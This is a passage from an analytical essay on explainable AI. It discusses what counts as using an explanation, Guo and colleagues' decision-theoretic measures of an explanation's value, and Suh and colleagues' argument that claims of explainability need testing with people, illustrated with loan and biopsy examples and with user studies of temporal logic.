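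The claim that opaque models rule out true explanations is also doubtful. Páez points to the randomness in how developers select data and train and evaluate these models, but a trained classifier normally computes the same output from the same input every time, and a computer can record each step. The record would be true and complete but much too long for anyone to follow, which makes it a real-life counterpart of Craver's simulation. An anti-psychologist has every reason to call it an explanation. Suzuki and Wang's proof is consistent with this, because it shows that completely faithful explanations of some models must be long, not that they cannot exist. Páez's recommendation might still be justified for a different reason, which is that people cannot understand the true explanations of opaque models that are available.

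Shorter true explanations may also be available. Mattioli and colleagues describe a growing interest in formal methods, which use logic to derive explanations with guarantees. One kind, the abductive explanation, is a minimal set of facts about a case that is sufficient for the model's prediction. In the loan example, the first lender rejects every applicant with an income below 2. An income below 2 is therefore a true and very short explanation of some of the lender's decisions, and Páez's argument gives no reason not to call it an explanation.

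Páez also requires correctness. He first asks that a stand-in model be as faithful as possible to the original and that its limits be fully disclosed. He then asks that its intended users be able to understand it, and says experiments are needed to find out which kinds of model people understand. In 2019 he could cite very few such experiments. One compared decision tables, decision trees and rules on credit-scoring problems, and its only participants were 51 graduate business students.

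## What it means to use an explanation

Páez wanted experiments on which kinds of model people understand. Anyone who runs one has to decide what to measure, and people who do well on one measure may do badly on another. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. They sorted the measures into trust, understanding, usability and how well people perform when working with an AI. They also separated subjective understanding, which people report themselves, from objective understanding, which is measured by a test. Explanations improved subjective understanding, but the results for objective understanding were mixed.

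### Five kinds of use in the loan example

People count at least five things as using an explanation: liking it, predicting the model's output with it (forward simulation), answering what-if questions, stating the model's rule, and making a better decision. The rejected loan applicant, who has an income of 4 and has missed 3 payments, can succeed at some of these and fail at others. Suppose the lender's letter gives the attributions of −2 for income and −6 for missed payments, the average score of 7, and the approval mark of 4.

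The applicant may well like this letter, which is short and gives a plausible-sounding reason. But many applicants would probably have liked it just as much with the scores swapped.

Forward simulation is easy, because SHAP values add up to the gap between the average and the output. The applicant calculates 7 − 2 − 6 = −1, sees that this is below 4, and correctly predicts a rejection. The same arithmetic would give the right prediction for every applicant, even to someone who knew nothing about the rule, because the explanation more or less contains the output. In a harder version of the test, people would study some explained cases and then predict new ones without explanations. One explained case is not enough for that, because two different lenders' rules fit this applicant's case.

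For the same reason, the applicant can't say whether 2 missed payments would have been few enough. A different letter could answer that question and still leave the rule a mystery:

| What the letter says | Predict this decision | Say whether 2 missed payments would be enough | State the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions of −2 and −6, average of 7, approval mark of 4 | Yes | No | No |
| "We would have approved you with 1 missed payment, but not with 2" | Yes | Yes | No |
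| "Score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments; we approve at 4" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row assumes the applicant can do arithmetic. Someone who can recite the rule but can't multiply by 3 would fail everything except stating it.

Whether the letter helps the applicant decide better also depends on the applicant's circumstances. Someone who knows the rule can work out that an applicant with 3 missed payments needs an income of 6.5, and one with 2 needs an income of 5. An applicant who can meet neither condition may just try another lender, as someone who didn't understand the rule would have done. People can also decide better without understanding anything. A note that said only "apply again in two years" might be the most useful letter, even though it would explain nothing.

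The gap is wider for a loan officer who makes the final decision and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. The officer could know the scoring rule by heart and still be no better at judging applicants, because the rule describes only how the model scores them. The attribution might help an officer who also knows that the applicant's 3 missed payments all fell during a hospital stay. Missed payments account for 6 of the 8 points that separate this applicant from the average, so the officer has a good reason to overrule the model.

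### Ratings and predictions as stand-ins for decisions

Ratings and forward simulation are much easier to collect than real decisions, so researchers often use them as stand-ins. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether this works in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). People recruited online looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

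In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
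| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while people who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredients, even though they caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. This advantage did not show up in forward simulation, where people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation.

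Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and follow the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this idea: when 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. They presumably studied the explanations because they had to talk about them.

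The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Overall accuracy on the real decisions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and forward simulation correctly predicted this. But it missed the difference between them when the AI was wrong, which is when an explanation matters most.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that explanations helped. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, against 68% for people who saw only recommendations. But the second group had only 19 people, and the significance test treated all 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people, which makes the difference look more certain than it was. The researchers did repeat both experiments and got the same main results. The study is indirect evidence about feature attributions, because the AI was simulated and neither kind of explanation gave scores to inputs.

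### Measuring the value of an explanation

If stand-ins can mislead, one could define use directly as better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which they revised in 2026, do this with decision theory. They describe each use of an explanation as a decision problem with these parts:

- The **actions** are what the reader can choose between, such as ordering a biopsy or not.
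- The **states** are the ways the world might be, such as the patient having the disease or not. The reader doesn't know the true state when choosing.
- The **utility** u(a, s) is a number for how good action a is when the state is s.
- The **signals** are the information the reader has before choosing. They normally include the model's inputs X, its prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z.

The evaluator also needs the probability of each combination of signal and state, usually estimated from past cases. Guo and colleagues claim that this approach covers any use in which a true state exists and the reader is uncertain about it. Their examples include pricing houses and debugging models.

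They then imagine a perfect reasoner who knows all these probabilities. On seeing a signal v, this reasoner works out how likely each state now is and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average result is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

The inner part, E[u(a, s) | v], is the expected utility of an action given the signal. The reasoner picks the action that makes it largest, and E_v averages over all the signals that might turn up. No reader who has the same signals can do better on average. A reasoner without any signals has to take the same action in every case, and the best result this allows is the baseline:

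R(∅) = max_a E[ u(a, s) ]

Let D be the decisions people make without the explanation, B the average utility they achieve with it, and B₀ the average utility they achieve without it.

- Theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)
- Human-complementary value = R(D ∪ X) − R(D)
- Behavioural value = B − B₀

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by telling individual cases apart. The human-complementary value is what the inputs would add for a perfect reasoner who already knew what people had decided. It is small when people's decisions already reflect most of the information they could get from the inputs. The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect on people's results, which researchers can measure by randomly choosing who receives it.

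Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the first two before running any experiment with people. Otherwise, if an explanation fails to help, researchers can't tell whether the explanation was bad or the task left no room for improvement.

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, so randomly chosen words would have the same theoretic value as a perfect explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes researchers check the task first. To compare explanations, they split the theoretic value into R(Z) − R(∅), which is what a perfect reasoner could learn from the explanation alone, and R(X) − R(Z), which is what the explanation leaves out.

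### A biopsy decision in numbers

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 0.5 risk of a disease and the other half a 0.1 risk. A doctor who reads a patient's scan properly can tell which group the patient belongs to. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Leaving the patient alone is worth 0.4 either way.

The average risk is 0.3, so ordering a biopsy for every patient scores 0.3 on average. Ordering none scores 0.4, so the baseline is the higher score, 0.40. A perfect reasoner with the scans orders biopsies only for high-risk patients, and scores an average of 0.5 on them and 0.4 on low-risk patients. Each group makes up half the patients, so the benchmark is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and the theoretic value is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05.

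Now suppose the doctors see the scans and a model's predictions but no explanations. They correctly leave all the low-risk patients alone but order biopsies for only half of the high-risk ones. With explanations, they order biopsies for 90% of the high-risk patients.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
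| With explanations | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.445 |

The behavioural value is only 0.445 − 0.425 = 0.02, but the doctors could have gained at most 0.025, since nobody can exceed 0.45. The explanations therefore produced four-fifths of the possible gain.

The human-complementary value is also 0.025 here, provided that the doctors' choice among the high-risk patients is unrelated to who is ill. A perfect reasoner who saw only the doctors' original decisions could not improve on them. The patients the doctors did not biopsy have an average risk of about 0.23, too low to justify a biopsy. So R(D) is 0.425, and adding the scans raises it to 0.45.

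These two figures need not match. Imagine doctors who misread the scans, so that they order biopsies for all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones. They achieve only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. A perfect reasoner who knew their habits could do the opposite of whatever they decided and reach 0.45 without looking at a scan. The human-complementary value is therefore zero, yet an explanation that corrected the doctors' mistakes would have a behavioural value of 0.20, which is four times the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value when people start out below the baseline. A low human-complementary value is therefore not a safe reason to abandon an explanation, because the doctors' decisions may contain the right information even if the doctors use it badly.

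With real data, the hard part is estimating the probabilities. If every chest X-ray in a dataset is unique, a perfect reasoner who has memorised the dataset will get every case right, and the score will be meaningless. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the benchmark holds on cases they had set aside. On hospital data about heart problems, with a payoff of 0.5 for no biopsy, they put the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. On their own, LIME and SHAP carried less information about the patient's condition than explanations that showed similar cases, and all of them carried much less than the inputs.

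An example in the earlier version of the paper shows how much people may already know. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material lowered a perfect reasoner's average percentage error in estimating its price by 24.2%. When the reasoner also had human estimates of the price, the same facts lowered the error by only 9%.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

A natural way to find an explanation's value would be to give it to the perfect reasoner and see how much the benchmark rises. Guo and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 1, that it does not rise at all:

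R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

The proof is short:

1. A program computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. Once these are fixed, only one explanation is possible, whatever the state of the world.
2. Anyone who has the inputs and the prediction could therefore produce the explanation without learning anything more about the state.
3. Anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation and be left with the inputs and the prediction.
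4. According to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, if someone can turn signal V into signal W without knowing anything more about the state, then V is worth at least as much as W in every decision problem. Here the conversion works in both directions, so the two sides are equal.

In the biopsy case, a perfect reasoner with the scan already reaches 0.45, and a feature attribution for the model's prediction cannot raise that.

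The theorem implies that a standard explanation helps people with a decision only if they reason imperfectly. By the same argument, the prediction itself is useless to a perfect reasoner who has all the model's inputs. Diagnostic models can still be useful to doctors, so the theorem is no reason to think that doctors have no use for explanations.

Guo and colleagues describe two problems that an explanation could remedy. Some readers can't take in the inputs clearly, like a doctor who can't make out part of a scan, and may find the explanation easier to take in. Others know the probabilities but choose badly, perhaps because they're short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether to follow the model in a given case, for instance by letting them check whether the highest-scoring inputs are ones they would have considered important. A doctor who sees that the cancer model's attribution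 highlights the hospital's name has good grounds to ignore its prediction. But this check requires some knowledge of the subject. A reader who knows nothing about which inputs go with which outcomes, or about how reliable the model is, can't benefit unless the explanation directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

The theorem also may not hold for the loan applicant, because Step 1 assumes that the same inputs and prediction always lead to the same explanation, whatever the state. This is true when the state is a fact about a patient, but it can fail when the state is a fact about the model. Suppose an applicant with an income of 4 and 4 missed payments knows that the lender uses one of the two rules from the earlier example, but not which one. Both rules lead to rejection, but the first gives attributions of −2 and −9, and the second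 gives −2 and −12. If the lender had said only "rejected", even a perfect reasoner would learn from the attributions which rule the lender used, and therefore whether 2 missed payments would be few enough.

One of Guo and colleagues' own examples has this form. An auditor tries to find out what kind of data a model was trained on, and an explanation based on the model's internal workings could reveal this even to a perfect reasoner. In such cases, R(X) is not an upper limit on what readers can achieve with the explanation. Proposition 1 therefore applies to people who use a model to learn about the world, but not necessarily to people who want to learn about the model.

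### What the theorem means for the definitions

A defender of property-based definitions can use Proposition 1. The same attribution has a behavioural value of 0.02 for the doctors and zero for a perfect reasoner. It is equally correct in both cases, so the difference must come from the readers. If the doctors learned to read scans better, that value would shrink, and the system might stop being explainable even though nobody had changed it, which would be a strange meaning for "explainable".

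This is a strong objection to equating explainability with behavioural value, but a weaker one to a use-based definition, which requires only that readers can do something with an explanation, even if they could have done it without one. A perfect reasoner who receives the lender's rule can answer every what-if question about it, even if the rule came as no surprise.

But if a definition looks only at what readers can do, doctors who throw the explanation away unread and then order the right biopsies would pass the test. To show that doctors used the explanation, researchers have to compare them with doctors who didn't get one, and that comparison measures a gain. The best solution is probably to test explanations on people who cannot yet do the task. Anyone in this group who succeeds with the explanation and would have failed without it has both used it and gained from it. This also fits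 Wilkenfeld's view that an act of explaining must improve somebody's understanding, since there is no point in explaining a rule to someone who has already mastered it.

The theorem is also a problem for property-based definitions. A program that swapped the two loan attributions would also compute its output from the inputs and the prediction, so the swapped attributions and the correct ones are equally useless to a perfect reasoner who wants to know whether the applicant will repay. Anyone who thinks correct attributions improve such decisions has to explain how they help an imperfect reader. Mathematical analysis of the attributions alone cannot establish that they do, because this is a claim about people.

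### Sentiment classification

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from an experiment on sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a review is positive or negative. The state was the review's true sentiment, the action was the label a person chose, and the utility was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The behavioural values of the explanations were close to zero.

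Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected the data in studies with 1,626 people, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In two tasks, participants labelled 50 reviews of beers or books with help from a model that was right 84% of the time, about as often as they were on their own. Some saw the reviews with the words LIME scored highest highlighted, while others saw phrases that a researcher had picked out by hand. The third task used questions from a law school admission test, with explanations written by people.

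Everyone who worked with the model, with or without explanations, saw its recommendation and its confidence, which is an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. On the beer reviews, people who saw only these were right 89% of the time, against 88% for people who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted label. The reviews were unambiguous, so there was room for improvement of 11 percentage points over the 89%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME.

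The near-zero effects therefore concern what explanations add to a confidence score. This is a demanding comparison because the score is already direct information about the state. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman, blogging as Jessica, finds it ironic that researchers often don't count uncertainty estimates as part of explainable AI.

The explanations influenced people even though their average effect on accuracy was near zero. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, highlighting or arguing for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They were using the explanations as a reason to agree with the model. People's opinions of the system also improved, at least with the best explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57%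 of those who saw only its confidence.

Bansal and colleagues also point out that "deciding better" depends on the comparison. In earlier studies, explanations raised people's accuracy only where the model was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one of these studies, which used fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have improved their results.

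### What the meta-analysis counted

Guo and colleagues support their case with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which they say found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. They describe it as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which provided an explanation. The meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), actually covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is one measured difference in performance, expressed in standard deviations, and a single experiment can yield several. Explanations were present for 142 of the 370 effect sizes, or 38%.

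Guo and colleagues report that people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when there was an explanation and by 0.65 when there was not. The combination did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.25 with an explanation and 0.21 without. The difference between having an explanation and not having one was not significant in either comparison.

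However, this is weak evidence about behavioural value. Each effect size compares people who have an AI with people who don't, or with the AI alone, so it measures the combined effect of the AI and the explanation. The experiments that provided explanations may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, models or participants. The category includes every kind of explanation, from feature attributions to similar examples, so some kinds could be useful even if others are not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

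Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later found evidence that explanations do help. They used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that people gained significantly more from working with an AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The comparison is again between different experiments, and the researchers call it exploratory and warn against interpreting it causally. It is also weak evidence about feature attributions in particular, because a generative model's explanations are more likely to be written in sentences. Still, the 2024 result no longer supports a general claim that explanations don't improve decisions.

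### When the utility is wrong

Everything in the framework depends on the utility function, which somebody has to choose. In the biopsy case, the payoff of 0.4 for not doing a biopsy means a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.4. Another hospital might set the payoff differently. The table varies this payoff while keeping the patients and the doctors' behaviour the same.

| Payoff for no biopsy | Baseline | Benchmark | Theoretic value | Behavioural value |
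|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.02 |

At a payoff of 0.60, no patient should have a biopsy, so an explanation that leads doctors to order more of them does harm. At 0.05, every patient should have one. A perfect reasoner would then gain nothing from the scans, but the explanation is worth more to the doctors than in any other row, because they were ordering far too few biopsies. Under a use-based definition that required a positive behavioural value, the same system would be explainable in one hospital and not in another, even though the doctors in both understood the same things.

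When the right utility is unclear, Guo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for every threshold at which the reader might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the worst result. For these patients the worst theoretic value is zero, as the top and bottom rows show, so we can't learn much from it about whether explanations could help at a particular hospital. The method works better for comparing two signals, because if one is worth at least as much as the other at every threshold, it's the better signal for any utility.

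The utility function may also leave out something that matters, and no choice of threshold will fix that. In the biopsy example, the payoff for not doing a biopsy is the same whether the patient is ill or healthy. Guo and colleagues set these payoffs equal because nobody observes the disease without a biopsy, but the patient would presumably care about the difference.

A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post took this further with the case of a loan officer whose AI recommends rejecting an applicant. The explanation is that the applicant has less job security because of being trans, and the officer grants the loan. If the utility counts only repayments, the explanation may have made the officer's decision worse. The officer would say that the explanation revealed an unfair reason, and that the utility should have included fairness from the start. An evaluator could add fairness to the utility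 only after somebody had noticed the problem, and here the officer noticed it because of the explanation.

Another commenter observed that a radiologist who is responsible for the outcome may refuse to use a model that comes without explanations, however accurate it is. An explanation could then be worth having even if it made individual decisions slightly worse, because the radiologist would not use the model without it.

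Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. The 2025 version of the paper also concedes that for some decisions, such as whether to invest in a new kind of company, evaluators have no relevant past cases for estimating the probabilities.

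## The argument that explainability requires testing with people

Suh and colleagues think developers should not call a system explainable until somebody has tested its explanations on people. They wrote their paper because they kept finding claims of explainability that had no evidence from readers to support them. Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure what an explanation does for the people who receive it.

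### An explanation as a signal

Written out in full, Suh and colleagues' comparison of an explanation to a signal amounts to roughly this argument:

1. An explanation is a signal to a reader.
2. The signal succeeds only if the reader receives it and understands it correctly.
3. To call a system explainable is to claim that its explanations succeed.
4. Only tests with people can confirm that they do.
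5. So if nobody has tested a system's explanations with people, the claim that it is explainable is unsupported.

Suh and colleagues don't state premise 3, and anyone with a property-based definition will reject it. On such a definition, calling the lender's system explainable may just mean that it supplies correct and brief scores, which a programmer can check without involving any applicants. Suh and colleagues answer that without confirmation from readers, there is no difference between "explainable" AI and any other kind. This is too strong, because a system that supplies correct scores differs from one that supplies none. But developers usually promise more than correct scores. According to Suh and colleagues, developers argue that their methods make AI more usable and effective for the people who work with it. A developer who promises that has accepted premise 3, however they define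 explainability.

Most of the untested papers that Suh and colleagues read offered other evidence, such as the algorithm's performance and a few sample outputs. Some authors treated their explanations as obviously intuitive because they were short or in plain language, but Suh and colleagues point out that a short text in one's own language can still be baffling. Other authors had designed their models with help from subject experts. That makes a meaningful signal more likely, but Suh and colleagues still want testing on more people than the one or two experts who helped.

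### Drug trials and biased participants

Suh and colleagues also compare explanations to drugs. A pharmaceutical company would not sell a new drug without clinical trials, even if biology, simulations and experiments on mice all suggested it worked. They ask why anyone should release an explainable model for high-risk decisions without testing it on its users. Promising drugs often fail in patients, so the strength of the comparison depends on whether explanations that look fine to their designers also often fail with readers.

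Critics of human testing often object that people are biased and that a representative sample is hard to assemble. Suh and colleagues reply that both complaints apply to the datasets that AI researchers use to measure accuracy. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reflects the biases of the people who made it, took a long time to build, and may not match the conditions in which people will use a model, yet researchers still use it. A researcher who relies on ImageNet therefore can't consistently dismiss every experiment with people as biased. A particular experiment can still be poor. For example, a test with twenty students is a poor guide to how radiologists will read an explanation.

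Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, report that some researchers think people favour simple explanations that match what they already expect, and that tests with people therefore penalise methods that follow the model more closely. This is a serious problem for ratings but a smaller one for tests with right answers, because liking the letter doesn't help an applicant say whether 2 missed payments would have been few enough.

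Nauta and colleagues also mention that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test with people. Researchers could use formal tests to reduce that number, or replace the people with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested 14 models as replacements across five studies and found that how much they agreed with people depended on the model and the task.

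The paper also states that a model will rank two explanations correctly if its errors in predicting people's scores differ by less than the gap between those scores. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with explanation A and 60% with explanation B, a gap of 10 points. A model that overestimates both scores by 15 points still ranks A first. A model that overestimates A by 2 points and B by 14 predicts 72% and 74%, so it ranks B first. Nobody can know these errors without human results, so *Beyond Proxy Metrics* recommends using the models for preliminary evaluation and for deciding which human studies to run first.

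Premise 4 is more plausible if it allows evidence from similar readers with similar explanations. If the lender prints its scoring rule, nobody needs an experiment to find out whether accountants can use it, because we already know they can do the multiplication. That knowledge is still evidence about people, even though it doesn't come from testing this explanation. Suh and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how to treat a paper that builds on earlier results without testing its own new method.

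### How often researchers test with people

To find out how many claims their argument applies to, Suh and colleagues spent three months refining a literature search with a professional librarian. They searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. Sixteen of those were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 and found that 128 included some kind of human evaluation. Since 128 is 0.7% of 18,254, Suh and colleagues concluded that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with humans.

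The 0.7% is a lower bound, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers for experiments. A paper reached the group of 253 only if its title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search did not match "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, or "participants". A paper that described its experiment only in those words, or only in the main text, therefore counted as having no human evaluation.

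Suh and colleagues admit that such searches are imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The count does seem likely to be several times too low. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that contained user studies, nearly five times the 128. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%.

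Reviewers who looked inside the papers found much higher shares:

| Survey | Papers | How the reviewers looked for tests | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | Search of titles and abstracts, then manual review of 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at 12 major conferences, 2014–2020 | Manual review of the main text | 22% |
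| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 on computer security | Manual review | 14% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | Questions to a language model | 11% |

These surveys cover different kinds of paper, so their figures measure different things. Nauta and colleagues left out appendices, so they may have missed a few experiments. They found that only 23% of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, chose their 75 papers as representative examples from more than 300, and the median user study among the 75 had 8 participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. They compared 25 of the language model's answers with their own and agreed with 88%.

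Perhaps 10% to 20% of papers at the venues these reviewers examined report a test with people. That is far more than 0.7%, but still a minority. The argument about signals doesn't depend on the count, because it would apply even to a single untested claim in a field where everybody else ran experiments.

Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues counted were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many of the evaluations simply asked people whether something was explainable, or whether the new method was more explainable than an alternative with grammatical errors. The answers don't confirm that anyone understood the explanation correctly, as premise 2 requires. Papers also counted for running a test whatever the result, so one that reported that its explanations had confused everyone would have been among the 128.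 Although the survey misses many tests with people, it also counts some papers that don't show that people understood anything. Pičulin and colleagues have similar complaints about their 607 papers. Most of the user studies had no baseline for comparison or no placebo explanations, which would show whether people respond to the content of an explanation or just to getting one.

### Experiments on temporal logic

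Part of the Lincoln Laboratory team behind the survey had already tested explanations written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. In signal temporal logic (STL), for example, one formula can require a robot to stay away from its opponents at every step from 0 to 30, and another can require it to reach a flag at some step in that period. A specification is a set of such formulas. It defines exactly what the robot's plans must satisfy, it is often short, and anyone who knows the symbols can translate it into English. Researchers in the field have often called specifications human-interpretable for these reasons.

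In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. Participants learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with the notation, and practised with feedback. Each of them then judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team, and participants had to choose one of three answers:

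- The specification is valid, because every plan it allows wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that it allows would lose.

They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to get 50%.

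Participants leaned towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, a specification might tell the robot to reach the flag without telling it to avoid its opponents. Many of the plans it allows win, and a reader who imagines one of those will approve a specification that can also send the robot straight into an opponent, which is the worst kind of mistake in a safety check.

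Neither writing the specifications out in English nor drawing them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. Scores rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With only 13 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Suh and colleagues cite this result as evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about methods they helped to create. That claim goes beyond the experiment, in which experts from outside research groups judged specifications that Siu's team had prepared.

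Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) used an easier task in *Little Tricky Logic*, an earlier study of a related language, linear temporal logic (LTL). They did the study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They asked students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers in the three rounds that used the final questions.

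| | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of the errors came from misconceptions. In LTL, "red until green" means the green light must eventually come on. About half of the 57 students and two of the researchers missed this.

People in Greenman's study could mostly read a formula, while people in Siu's study mostly could not tell what a whole specification would allow. Training accounts for some of the difference, since nearly everyone in Greenman's study had taken a course on the logic or used it in research. But the tasks also differ. A reader can translate every line of a specification correctly and still overlook a plan that satisfies all the lines but loses the game.

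Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people with that task. They asked some participants to draw routes that obeyed a specification before judging it, and told some of those participants whether their routes were correct. Participants chose between only two answers this time, valid and invalid, so guessing would give 50%. People who just read the specification got 62% right, people who drew routes got 66%, and people who drew routes and received feedback got 67%. The differences were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent.

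None of these studies concerns feature attributions, and checking every plan that a specification allows is a demanding task. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots, whose operators would have different training and more at stake. But people did badly at using the specifications to check a system, even though the specifications were exact and fairly short, and every symbol had a meaning that could be put into English. Researchers had concluded from such properties that people could do this. Explanations that look fine to their designers can evidently fail with readers, as the comparison with drug trials assumes, although studying one kind of explanation doesn't show how often this happens.

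### Usable and shown to be usable

Tests with people may be the best evidence that a system is explainable without being part of what "explainable" means. Sugar is soluble before anyone stirs it into tea, because solubility depends on what would happen if someone did. Whether applicants can use a letter likewise depends on what would happen if they tried. A test can reveal whether the letter is usable, but this is already settled before anyone runs the test.

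If testing were part of the definition, a lender's system would become explainable on the day a study succeeded, even though its scoring rule, letters and applicants were the same as the day before. A competitor's identical system, used with similar applicants, would not be explainable if the competitor had no budget to test it. A study could also succeed by luck, perhaps because it recruited a dozen unusually numerate applicants. If a larger study then showed that most applicants could not use the letters, we would naturally say that the system had never been explainable, but under the definition it became explainable when the first study succeeded.

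The comparison with drugs also supports this point. If researchers find in a trial that a drug lowers blood pressure, the drug already had that ability before the trial began.

Some words apply only to things that have been tested. A car model is crash-tested only if somebody has crashed one, however well it would have done. People could agree to use "explainable" in the same way, as a label that a system earns through testing. They would then need another word for the property the tests are meant to detect, and "explainable" seems the obvious choice.

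Suh and colleagues can be read as making testing part of the definition of explainability, or as saying only that testing is needed to confirm a claim of explainability. Most of their argument is about confirmation, which doesn't require testing to be in the definition. Their remark that unconfirmed explainable AI is no different from any other AI seems to go further, but they could drop it without losing much.

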